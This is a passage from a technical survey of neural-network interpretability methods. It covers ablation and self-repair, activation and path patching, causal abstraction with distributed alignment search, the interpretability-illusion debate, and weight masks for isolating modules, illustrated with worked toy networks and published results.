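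Carrying is still a causal role, so the claim that the network needs R is correct. Concluding that R does addition is the false positive.

### Compensation after damage

Ablation can also make an important part look unimportant. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared two measures of a layer's importance in a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed factual statements. The direct effect is the amount the layer itself adds to the logit of the predicted token, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is the change in that logit when the layer is ablated and later layers can change in response. One would expect the total effect to be larger, since ablation also removes the input that later layers use from the ablated layer.

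For most layers that McGrath and colleagues removed from a language model, the leading token's logit fell by less than the layer had directly contributed to it. When they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its own contribution, and late MLP blocks, which normally lower this logit, lowered it less. These responses restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers. At layer 23 of 32, where the pattern was clearest, compensation accounted for 92% of the variance in the changes that followed an ablation. The model was trained without dropout, which some researchers had suspected was the reason models learn to compensate.

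Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that models compensate for the removal of single attention heads on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. The amount varied widely between tokens, and on some tokens the correct logit rose after the head was removed.

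Some of this repair needs no backup, because transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard size before producing the output. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the rescaling amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they regard the figure as rough. How often the amplification occurs also depends on the replacement value. For one head, on the tokens where it contributed most, amplification occurred in 91% of cases with resampling and in all cases with zeroing.

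They traced another part of the repair to small sets of neurons that partly cancel a head's output. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$, removing the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. The head's net contribution was $0.3x$ from the start, so no other component has taken over its function.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this kind of release explains self-repair generally. They gradually varied a signal that four language models use to judge statements true or false. A dose $\lambda$ of 1 leaves the signal intact, 0 puts it halfway between its values for a true statement and a matching false one, and −1 swaps it for the opposite value. On this scale, zero or mean ablation is an arbitrary dose that differs between prompts. A backup that switches on after damage should stay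 flat at first and then rise. Instead, the contribution of a later unit $r$ was close to a straight line,

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

Of the 81 units tested, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. 52 of them had negative slopes, so they contributed more as the signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call these units counterweights. The team had picked units whose weights point towards words for truth or falsity, so the proportion is weak evidence about the rest of the network.

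The best-documented backups are in GPT-2 small. On sentences like the one about Anna and Tom, three "name-mover" heads help write the correct name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three reduces the correct name's lead over the other name only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the combined contribution of eight other heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues held those eight at their original outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57, so the eight heads' response had made up for part of the loss.

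These results fit a gradual response better than a switch. The eight heads were already contributing before the damage, and their contribution grew as more name-movers were removed. But their positive contribution tripled, which is hard to describe as only a loss of negative contribution. Heads may both contribute more and subtract less. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that in another small model, Pythia-410M, removing ten retrieval heads one at a time steadily increased the backup response while suppression by other heads fell almost to zero.

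### Two backup paths

In the network that outputs the larger of $p$ and $q$, the apparent importance of each path depends on the replacement value. The table gives the network's accuracy over all 100 pairs of digits.

| Part removed | Replaced with zero | Replaced with the average, 9 | Replaced with the value for a randomly drawn pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| P alone or Q alone | 100% | 55% | 53% |
| P and Q together | 1% | 10% | 7% |

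Replacing the paths with zeros does damage only when both are removed. Replacing them with averages makes each path look necessary by itself, but the 45-point loss is entirely spoofing. Whenever the true sum is below 9, the false 9 becomes the output because it is larger. The best constant for a single path is zero, which correctly shows that the network can do without either one alone.

Gong and colleagues look for backups by measuring how much more important a part becomes after another part is removed. If removal means setting a part's activity to zero, removing Q doesn't affect performance while P is present but lowers it by 99 points when P is absent. Removing an idle part has no effect in either case. They prove that a part's activity, gradient and individual ablation effect in the intact network sometimes cannot distinguish a dormant backup from an idle part. In GPT-2 small, their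 method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed from the intact model alone. The method requires the researcher to know which part to remove first.

Removing the three name-movers and their eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. In Kousar and Zia's image classifiers, removing every block of one type did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the sum of the single removals. The shuffled changes compounded far less. So the content of those blocks mattered, although removing them one at a time had hardly shown it.

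If removing part of a network leaves a behaviour intact, other parts may be compensating, or the behaviour may not depend on that part. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity. The experimenters ranked its 324 attention heads by how well their attention matched known gene regulation, and found that zeroing selected heads did not impair predictions about genetic perturbations. The paper attributes this to redundancy spread across the network, but the model may not use those attention patterns for the predictions at all. Redundancy would be the better explanation if removing more heads together destroyed the behaviour and removing a matched control set did not.

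### Keeping only the candidate

A sufficiency test, which keeps only the candidate, can disagree with a necessity test, as it does for each path in the two-path network. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) attributes such disagreements to how signals combine. Its example adds together two intermediate results, one that needs both $A_1$ and $A_2$ and another that needs either $A_3$ or $A_4$.

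The smallest set that can preserve the behaviour alone contains $A_1$, $A_2$ and one of $A_3$ and $A_4$. The smallest set whose removal eliminates both results contains $A_3$, $A_4$ and one of $A_1$ and $A_2$. A search that favours small circuits will therefore miss a backup ($A_3$ or $A_4$) if it uses the keep-only test, and a required component ($A_1$ or $A_2$) if it uses the removal test.

Gong and colleagues combine the tests by checking whether a kept circuit responds to further damage the way the full model does. When they removed the name-movers from a circuit that lacked the backups, the resulting loss differed from the full model's by 0.47 logits. Adding the eight heads their method ranked highest reduced the difference to 0.24 logits.

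Keep-only tests replace nearly all of the network's activity at once, so they are especially prone to spoofing. A candidate may fail because the replacements corrupt its inputs. The "Prize" neuron does the combining, but it would fail without the copying head. A candidate usually has to include the parts that carry its inputs and outputs in order to pass, and passing does not show which of its parts do the computing.

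A candidate can also pass because errors elsewhere cancel. Suppose the network computes $y = p + u - v$, where $u$ and $v$ both equal $a$. Removing both leaves $y = p$, so only P appears to matter. Removing $u$ alone makes the output $b$, which is wrong for 90 of the 100 pairs. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) more strictly requires that the output survive the full or partial removal of any combination of the supposedly unimportant parts. There are too many combinations to try, so the method weakens each of these parts by a random amount and repeats the test with new random amounts. The claim that $u$ and $v$ are unimportant would soon fail, because the random amounts would almost never weaken them equally.

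## What does swapping internal activity between inputs show?

Resample ablation replaces a part's activity with its activity on another input and measures how much worse the network performs. Activation patching is the same operation, except that the researcher chooses the other input so that a particular outcome will be informative. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The researcher runs the model on this sentence and stores one component's activity, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored activity substituted for that component's own. If the model now outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component carries information about the landmark or its location, and later layers use it.

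The source is the input that supplies the stored activity, and the base is the input on which the model is running. The answer "Paris" is better evidence than just any error, because a claim about what the component carries predicts that specific answer. Ablation tests only whether the component matters. It usually produces some wrong answer, which many different claims about the component predict equally well.

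### Reading the outcome of a swap

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a network that adds three digits, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The intact network outputs 6 for the base input (1,2,3) and 15 for the source input (4,5,6). During the base run, the researcher replaces the activity of some part $L$ with its activity from the source run. The resulting output depends on what information $L$ carries.

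| What $L$ carries | Calculation after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | (4 + 5) + 3 | 12 |
| Only $a$ | 4 + 2 + 3 | 9 |
| The total | 4 + 5 + 6 | 15 |
| Nothing that the output depends on | 1 + 2 + 3 | 6 |

Ablating $L$ would disrupt the sum in each of the first three cases, so it could not separate them.

A single swap can still mislead. Each digit of this source is exactly 3 higher than the matching digit of the base, so a part that carries only $b$ or only $c$ would also give 9, and a part that carries any two of the digits would give 12. The source (2,4,7) is better because its digits are higher than the base's by 1, 2 and 4, so each of the eight combinations of digits gives a different output, from 6 to 13. This source also helps to detect backups. Suppose the network keeps two copies of $a+b$ and uses their average, and the swap changes only one copy. With the first source,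 the output is $(3+9)/2 + 3 = 9$, the same as for a part that carries only $a$. With the second source, it is 7.5, which doesn't match any of the eight combinations.

Swapping activity can't distinguish between claims that predict the same output for every pair of inputs. If $L$ stores $a$ and $b$ as two separate numbers, swapping both has the same effect as swapping their sum. An output of 12 therefore shows that $L$ carries the information about $a$ and $b$ that determines the output, but not that the network has already added them. If a researcher can find a smaller part of $L$ that carries $a$ alone, the two numbers are still separate at that point. An output of 15 is even less informative, because swapping activity at any place that all the relevant information passes through will produce it. Swapping all three input digits together would give 15, and so would swapping a relay that only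 passes the finished total to the output.

### Single paths and fast estimates

Patching a component can affect everything that comes after it. Path patching limits the effect to one route. In GPT-2 small, sentences like the one about Anna and Tom provide an example. Makelov and colleagues describe earlier work that found four heads in layers 7 and 8 whose output indicates whether the repeated name came first or second. The name-mover heads in later layers use this signal in their queries, which makes them attend to the other name. A researcher could test this route in three steps:

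1. Run the model on a source sentence with the names in the opposite order, and store the output of the four heads.
2. Run the base sentence with that stored output in place and all other components before the name-movers held at their base activity. Record the queries that the name-movers compute.
3. Run the base sentence again, replacing only the name-movers' queries with the recorded ones.

Any change in the answer must have come through the queries. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) treats path patching as a recursive swap, since the activity inserted in the last step is the result of an earlier swap.

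Testing every part this way takes at least one new run per part. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all the single swaps at once. It needs one run on the base, one on the source, and one backward pass, the calculation that finds gradients during training. For a part with activity $h$ and an output measure $M$,

$$M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{base}} \approx (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial h}\right|_{\text{base}}.$$

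The gradient is the rate at which $M$ changes when $h$ changes slightly, and the formula assumes that this rate stays constant from the base activity to the source activity. In the adding network, a part that carries $a+b$ changes from 3 to 9 and has a gradient of 1, so the estimate is 6, which exactly matches the output's rise from 6 to 12.

The estimate can be badly wrong when the output is not a linear function of $h$. Suppose the output is zero until $h$ exceeds 5 and then equals $h-5$. At a base activity of 3 the gradient is zero, so the estimated effect of changing $h$ to 9 is zero, but the true effect is 4. For the opposite swap, from 9 to 3, the estimate is −6 and the true effect is −4. Attribution patching is therefore best used to choose candidates for actual patching. A researcher should also patch some of the parts with low estimates, since a false estimate of zero, as in the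 first swap, would hide a part that matters.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers can also use swaps to test a complete account of how a network solves a task. Geiger, Lu and colleagues start from a proposed algorithm with named variables. For the three-digit network, the algorithm might first compute $S = a+b$ and then output $S+c$. They then propose one location in the network for $S$ and another for $c$. In an interchange intervention, they make the same swap in both systems, setting $S$ in the algorithm to its value on the source input and the matching location in the network to its activity on that input. If the outputs agree for every base, source and variable, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simplified description that correctly predicts the effects of interventions.

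Trained networks rarely agree with a proposed algorithm on every swap. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps whose outcome the algorithm predicts:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbb{1}\big[\,N_{L \leftarrow s}(b) = A_{V \leftarrow s}(b)\,\big].$$

Here $D$ is a set of base-source pairs $(b,s)$. $N_{L\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's output on the base when location $L$ is set to the activity it has on the source, and $A_{V\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the algorithm's output on the base when variable $V$ is set to the value it has on the source. The bracketed term is 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise.

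*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that two systems can agree under corresponding interventions even when it is unclear where the network represents each variable. Only a stricter definition, constructive abstraction, supports a claim about modules, because it also requires each variable to have its own group of network parts, with no overlap between groups.

Interventions can reveal what ordinary test accuracy misses. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) describes image classifiers trained on digits whose ink was red exactly when the digit was large. The classifiers made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when only one variable changed, such as the digit or its colour, their outputs disagreed half the time with an account based on the digits' shapes, because they had learned to use the colour.

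Geiger, Lu and colleagues first showed that the method was useful on a harder task than addition. They trained two networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences full of words like "every", "no" and "not". A network based on the language model BERT got 88.5% of new examples right, and a simpler recurrent network got 46.3%. As candidate algorithms, they used simplified versions of the tree-shaped procedure that had generated the correct labels. Swaps showed a partial match to this structure in the BERT-based network and no sign of one in the recurrent network. This suggests that the better network succeeded because it had learned some of the right intermediate steps.

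### Looking for a direction

So far, each variable has had its own set of neurons. Many trained networks spread several variables over the same neurons, and then swapping whole neurons gives confusing results. Suppose the three-digit network stores $S = a+b$ and $c$ in two neurons,

$$n_1 = S + 2c, \qquad n_2 = 2S - c,$$

and computes its output as $(3n_1+n_2)/5$, which equals $S+c$. For the base (1,2,3), the neurons hold 9 and 3. For the source (4,5,6), they hold 21 and 12. Swapping only the first neuron gives 13.2, and swapping only the second gives 7.8. Neither number matches any of the earlier claims about what a part might carry.

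The network does keep $S$ separate from $c$, but along a direction that combines the neurons. Raising $S$ by 1 raises $n_1$ by 1 and $n_2$ by 2. If the researcher swaps only the activity along this direction, $n_1$ and $n_2$ both become 15, and the output is 12.

Distributed alignment search finds such directions automatically. It can look for one direction or for several, which together form a subspace. With $k$ perpendicular directions of length 1 as the rows of a matrix $R$, the patched activity is

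$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{base}} + R^\top R\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}).$$

The method leaves the network's weights fixed and adjusts $R$ by gradient descent until the outputs after a swap match those that the algorithm predicts. The researcher then measures accuracy on new pairs of inputs. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small network that received two pairs of items and had to decide whether the pairs were alike, meaning that the items matched in both pairs or differed in both. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. It did not fit any grouping of the network's neurons, but it did fit after a rotation of the hidden layer.

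In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) applied the search to a real version of the three-number example. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error, then searched each layer for 256-dimensional subspaces that carried single numbers, sums of two, or the total. They could locate each number separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. In the layers between, every hypothesis except the total correctly predicted the results of only some swaps. Among the sums of two numbers, the sum of the first two scored highest, probably because the model has access to the first number but not the third when it processes the second.

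The claim that a subspace carries the total had perfect accuracy in every layer, including the early ones where no addition had taken place. Pîslar and colleagues call this the trivial model because it specifies no intermediate steps. It is the 15 in the earlier table. A perfect score can therefore be worthless if the proposed algorithm isn't specific.

The partial scores are harder to interpret. An accuracy of 70% could mean that the algorithm describes the network correctly on most inputs, or that the network does something else that often gives the same result. Pîslar and colleagues suggest that the network is in different computational states on different inputs, which would make those states functional modes. They assigned each input to the account that worked best for it and left the remaining inputs to the trivial model. In a second task, on Boolean logic, no single account covered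 more than half of the 64 inputs with perfect accuracy, but one combination of two accounts covered 75%.

This shows that one algorithm need not fit all inputs equally well. It is weaker evidence that the network switches between modes, because the procedure grouped inputs by which swaps had already succeeded, and some grouping will nearly always look better than none. A stronger test would use a property of the input, such as the size of the first number, to predict which algorithm fits inputs that were not used to form the groups.

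Distributed alignment search needs an algorithm to supply the expected answers. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) removes this requirement. The investigator declares which answers a variable can produce and which of them each swap should yield, and the model itself supplies the expected answers. Setting the resulting subspace directly, without a source input, produced the requested answer in 94.8% of new cases. This demonstrates a high degree of control, but it does not show whether the model normally uses the subspace in this way.

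### Can a swap create the pathway it finds?

Makelov and colleagues argue that control and explanation can come apart. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number $x$ to its output using three hidden neurons:

$$h = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3.$$

The first neuron is disconnected from the output, like Q in the two-digit adding network. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. Only the third carries the number from input to output.

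We can now patch along the direction that combines the first two neurons equally, from a source of 5 into a base of 1. The base activity is (1, 0, 1) and the source activity is (5, 0, 5). They differ along this direction only because of the first neuron, but the patch changes the first two neurons equally. The patched activity is (3, 2, 1), and the output is $2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as for the source, even though the third neuron's activity hasn't changed. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion because the patch activates a pathway that the network never uses by itself.

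They then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, again with sentences like the one about Anna and Tom. The base and source sentences differed only in the order of the two names, so a successful swap should make the model prefer the wrong name. They used distributed alignment search to find one direction in the residual stream after layer 8 and another among the hidden neurons of that layer's MLP block. Earlier work had found no significant contribution from this block. In the table, a reduction of 100% means the correct name no longer has a higher logit on average.

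| Activity swapped | Reduction in the correct name's lead | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected portion | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Swapping one direction in the block had a much larger effect than swapping the whole block, even though the block contains that direction. Most of the direction's effect vanished when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of it that doesn't affect the block's output. The block has 3,072 hidden neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity have no effect on its output. A similar removal in the residual stream lowered the reduction only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

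Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Their first objection is that the test would also classify the third neuron in the copying network as an illusion, though everyone agrees that this neuron really carries the value. They split the neuron's direction into a part that the output weights map to zero, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching activity from input 5 into a run on input 1 gives an output of 5 along the whole direction, but by their calculation only 1.8 along the remainder alone.

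The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the remainder at its original length, which is less than 1, but Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length 1. Rescaling the remainder to length 1 gives an output of 5, so the objection fails, although Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to strengthen it. But the supposedly illusory direction also passes the rescaled test, because with only one output, both remainders point the same way. The copying network is therefore too simple for this test to settle anything. Makelov and colleagues concede in a footnote that the network's labels are somewhat arbitrary, because rotating the hidden layer would let the illusory direction and the third neuron swap roles. They add that in GPT-2 a similar relabelling would have to mix activity from separate components.

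The more general objection still holds, because nothing in training prevents a network's activity from varying along directions that the next weights map to zero. A real carrier may therefore point partly along such a direction, so finding a disconnected portion is not enough to dismiss the carrier.

Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. The swap in the MLP block flipped only 4.2% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% right, and they count this as a failure to find anything. They object that a measure based on logits can change a lot while the answers stay the same. Removing name features from GPT-2 had that result. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal. A component that reliably removes half of an answer's lead matters even if it cannot change the answer alone, because three such components together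 would change it.

The two sides disagree less about modules than their language suggests, since neither concludes that the MLP block carries the order of the names. Wu and colleagues obtained the same 4% there and found that the information sits mainly in the residual stream, where their search predicted 70% of swaps. They traced it to the attention heads of layer 8, but a search in any single head scored 0%, and the two heads that earlier work had singled out scored less than 20% together. A direction spread over many heads seems to carry the information. Swapping the whole block is a useful check in such cases, because a direction that works much better than the component containing it needs an explanation. There may be a dormant route, or two signals in the component that normally cancel.

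The dispute is one case of a wider problem. Patching can put a network into a state that no input produces, which is a form of spoofing. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two neurons whose normal activity fills a circle of radius $r$. One input can put the activity at the far right of the circle and another at the top. Combining the first neuron's value from the first input with the second neuron's value from the other gives a point $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, outside the circle. In experiments with three common methods, including a version of distributed alignment search, patched activity differed from natural activity more than samples of natural activity differed from each other.

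Such a departure does not invalidate a result if later weights don't pass on the unusual part of the activity, because that part then cannot affect the answer. It is a problem if it activates a normally silent route, as in the copying network, or changes behaviour in situations the experimenter doesn't test. Grant and colleagues reduced the departures by adding a term to the search that rewards realistic patched activity. This didn't lower the accuracy of the swaps in a 7-billion-parameter language model, so at least in that case the result had not depended on the unusual states.

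### Maps that can align almost anything

Distributed alignment search uses only rotations of a layer's activity. The definition of causal abstraction does not require this, and a more flexible map could find variables that a network stores in a curved or tangled form. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) removes the restriction and allows any reversible function $\phi$ that turns a layer's activity into an equally long list of new variables. To perform a swap, the researcher applies $\phi$ to the base and source activity, replaces some of the base's new variables with the source's, and applies the inverse of $\phi$ to return to ordinary activity.

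They proved that with no other limit on $\phi$, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as sentences can.
- Different inputs produce different activity in every layer, so no information about the input is lost.
- In every layer, there is some activity that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
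- The network solves the task.

These conditions are mild. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, the second condition almost always holds for transformers with random weights. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice.

The result holds for roughly the following reason. Because a layer's activity identifies the input, $\phi$ can compute the value of any variable in the algorithm and write it into the new variables. After a swap, the inverse of $\phi$ has to turn a new combination of variables back into ordinary activity. It can produce activity that makes the network give whatever answer the algorithm predicts, because the third assumption guarantees that such activity exists. The map therefore carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to preserve the input and respond to the activity it receives.

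The theorem doesn't show whether training can find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments. They first used a small network whose task was to compare two pairs of items. With a rotation, accuracy for the algorithm that checks both pairs fell substantially in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the variables were no longer available there. With a flexible map built from a reversible neural network, accuracy was nearly perfect in all layers. The most flexible map reached over 80% even when the network being studied had random weights. However, for a third algorithm, which first copies one of the four items, accuracy stayed near 50% with every map. Further experiments suggested that the map was too small for this algorithm.

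The results for language models were more striking. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the same kind of two-name sentences used for GPT-2. The algorithm records whether the names appear in the order A, B, A, B or A, B, B, A, then picks the name that should come next. A flexible map achieved perfect accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size. It could also align the algorithm with the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task. These experiments go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

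The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. The most flexible map had nearly perfect accuracy before, during and after learning, so its score did not indicate when the model acquired the ability. The accuracy of a rotation, however, rose with the model's performance.

### Limiting the map and testing it on new cases

One response is to permit only simple maps. Geiger, Harding and Icard define implementation relative to a class of permitted maps, so a claim that a network implements an algorithm is incomplete unless it specifies the class. They show why with a small circuit that compares two pairs. The circuit computes whether the first pair matches and computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, but it never separately checks the second pair. These two results together determine whether the second pair matches, so a reversible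 relabelling can turn the circuit into one that appears to check both pairs first. But setting the result of the first check in the relabelled circuit requires changing how the original circuit computes its answer. A class of maps that allows this is probably too broad.

Linear maps are the usual choice, and they have some independent support. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested the idea that a network represents a sequence as a sum of terms, each binding an item to its position. For small recurrent networks that copied or reversed sequences, they built replacement activity from this formula and passed it to the rest of the network, which produced the correct output 99.97% of the time on average. If activity has this form, replacing one item means replacing one term in a sum, which a linear map can do. The formula fit three large language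 models less closely, accounting for at least 60% of the variation in their activity.

Linear maps may also miss real variables. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) mentions schemes that represent a variable as an angle or a magnitude instead of a direction. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks that store sequences this way, but knew of no pretrained large language model that stored a variable with a causal role non-linearly. Even a linear map may learn some of the task itself. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, rotations, which are linear, sometimes predicted the results of swaps more accurately than the model performed the ordinary task. Running the same search on a copy of the network with random weights gives a baseline for how much the map can achieve alone.

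Sutter and colleagues find no principled way to choose how flexible a map should be. They recommend linear maps where there is reason to expect linear storage, and otherwise a compromise between the map's complexity and its accuracy. Their results also suggest testing the map on sentences with unfamiliar names, not just on new sentences. The flexible map handled new sentences when the names had appeared in training, but its accuracy was low when they had not.

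Wu and colleagues had similarly criticized a second experiment by Makelov and colleagues, which searched for a direction using a single pair of facts. A direction found this way only has to make the model return the source's answer for that pair, so there is no reason to expect it to work for other facts. As a counterexample, they point to a study of the language model Alpaca on a simple reasoning task, where about 85% of swaps had the predicted outcome even on inputs outside the domain used for the search. If an alignment also works on new names or facts, and the same search fails on a network with random weights, the alignment's success is much harder to attribute to the map.

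## Can one function be isolated in its own weights?

Ablation and patching change a network's activity, whereas a weight mask sets some of the trained network's weights to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Researchers can use masks to look for a set of weights that performs one function on its own and can be removed without impairing other functions.

Weights can be separate even where neurons are not. Suppose a network adds either $a$ and $b$ or $c$ and $d$, with zeros in place of the unused pair, and uses one hidden neuron for both:

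$$h = a+b+c+d, \qquad y = h.$$

Removing the weights on $a$ and $b$ stops only the first addition, whereas ablating the neuron stops both and makes the two functions look inseparable. Csordás and colleagues therefore look for modules among the weights.

### Learning a mask

Their method has five steps:

1. Train the network on the whole task, then freeze its weights.
2. Give each weight $w_i$ its own probability of staying in the network, $\sigma(l_i) = 1/(1+e^{-l_i})$, starting at 0.9.
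3. Run the network on examples of one function only. Each time, keep or drop every weight at random according to its probability. Adjust the numbers $l_i$ to reduce the network's errors plus a penalty for keeping weights, $\alpha \sum_i l_i$.
4. Keep the weights whose final probability is above 0.5, and test this subnetwork on every function.
5. Invert the mask, so that only the weights dropped in step 4 remain, and test again.

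Step 4 tests sufficiency, and step 5 tests necessity and specificity. If a function has its own module, the kept weights should perform that function and fail at the others, and the remaining weights should do the opposite. The inverted test is easy to interpret only when the modules are entirely separate. If two functions share even a few essential weights, removing one function's subnetwork will damage both.

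The mask keeps or drops each weight completely because a search that could rescale weights might give the network a function it had not learned. If the penalty strength, $\alpha$, is too low, unneeded weights stay in the mask and functions seem to share more weights than they do, while too high a value makes the search drop weights that the function needs. Csordás and colleagues chose $\alpha$ by training a mask on the full task, raising the penalty until accuracy began to fall, and then lowering it slightly. The resulting masks were stable. When the team trained two masks for the same pair of image classes, 93% of the weights kept by at least one mask were kept by both.

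### Addition and multiplication

They first trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the result. Both tasks used the same inputs and outputs, and an extra input specified which operation to perform. They tried a feedforward network and an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes its input over several steps. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent.

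| Weights kept | Feedforward: addition | Feedforward: multiplication | LSTM: addition | LSTM: multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Addition subnetwork | 100 | 0 | 100 | 3 |
| All but the addition subnetwork | 13 | 69 | 2 | 6 |
| Multiplication subnetwork | 1 | 100 | 2 | 100 |
| All but the multiplication subnetwork | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |

Each subnetwork performs its own operation perfectly and almost always fails at the other. Inverting the masks, which removes a subnetwork and keeps the rest, gives much weaker results. Only the feedforward network without its addition subnetwork still multiplies reasonably well, at 69%. Multiplication uses 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so removing its subnetwork probably removes many weights that addition also needs. The two operations share more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers.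 They are partly separate, but neither has a module that a researcher could remove without impairing the other.

With only the addition subnetwork, the feedforward network added the numbers even when the instruction was to multiply. In the same test, the LSTM usually gave an answer that was neither the sum nor the product, which suggests that its operations are more intertwined.

### Learning the same operation twice

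To test reuse, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to compute $a+b$ and $c+d$ as separate outputs. The networks learned two adders, although one could have served both pairs. Removing the first pair's weights left the LSTM with 2% accuracy on that pair and 100% on the other. Removing the second pair's weights left it with 2% on that pair and 99% on the other. This is a clean double dissociation between two modules that both perform addition. The feedforward network, which received one pair at a time, kept about 20% accuracy on the pair whose weights were removed and over 90% on the other.

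The two pairs had different input and output weights, so some separation was inevitable. But the LSTM's hidden layers were separate too. When the researchers inverted the mask only in the hidden layers and kept all the input and output weights needed for the full task, the LSTM scored 16% on the damaged pair and at least 97% on the other.

In a further test that left the input and output layers completely unmasked, accuracy was around 90% on both pairs, including the one whose hidden weights had been removed. The networks seem to contain backup adders that need input or output weights outside the full-task mask. The LSTM's 2% accuracy therefore shows that it cannot add the first pair after that particular removal, but not that the intact network has only one way to add it.

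The method might also have failed to detect shared weights. To check, Csordás and colleagues copied one pair's input and output weights over the other's, so that the pairs were indistinguishable in the hidden layers. The masks then showed almost complete sharing in those layers.

Few weights were reused even on a task where sharing should have been easy. A network learned to recognise handwritten digits with the pixels scrambled in one order, then another, and so on. Each new order required only a new first layer to undo the scrambling, and the researchers provided one each time. The later layers could have stayed the same, but the different orders shared less than 20% of those layers' weights until the network began to run out of free weights.

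Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is hard to learn because of routing. To share an adder, a network must bring both pairs to it in the same format and send each result to the right output. An ordinary network can only do this with its weights, which transform the numbers as they move them. Training rarely finds weights that deliver two different inputs in an identical form, and a second adder doesn't require any. This would explain why sharing depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on whether the operations were alike. (The arrangement of inputs also affected specialisation in Béna and Goodman's two-digit networks.)

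Attention solves only part of this problem. Because it moves information between positions, a transformer could use the same multiplier at two positions to compute both products in $ab + cd$. But computing $abc$ requires one multiplication to finish before the next starts, so the second has to happen in a later layer with different weights. These were small networks, though, and language models may reuse more of their parts.

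### Commands and image classes

A network that reuses its parts should be able to apply a rule to new combinations. SCAN tests this with artificial commands, such as "jump twice", that a network must translate into sequences of moves. Csordás and colleagues trained an LSTM and a transformer on a random sample of all types of command, then trained masks on restricted sets, including one in which "jump" appeared only by itself. They reasoned that if the networks followed general rules, the restricted examples would depend on the same weights as the rest, and the masks would keep those weights. With the masks applied, accuracy on the excluded combinations dropped sharply. In the "jump" case, the mask had removed almost half of the LSTM's output weights for that move. Masks trained on easy mathematics problems, such as differentiation and sorting, also reduced accuracy on harder problems of the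 same kind.

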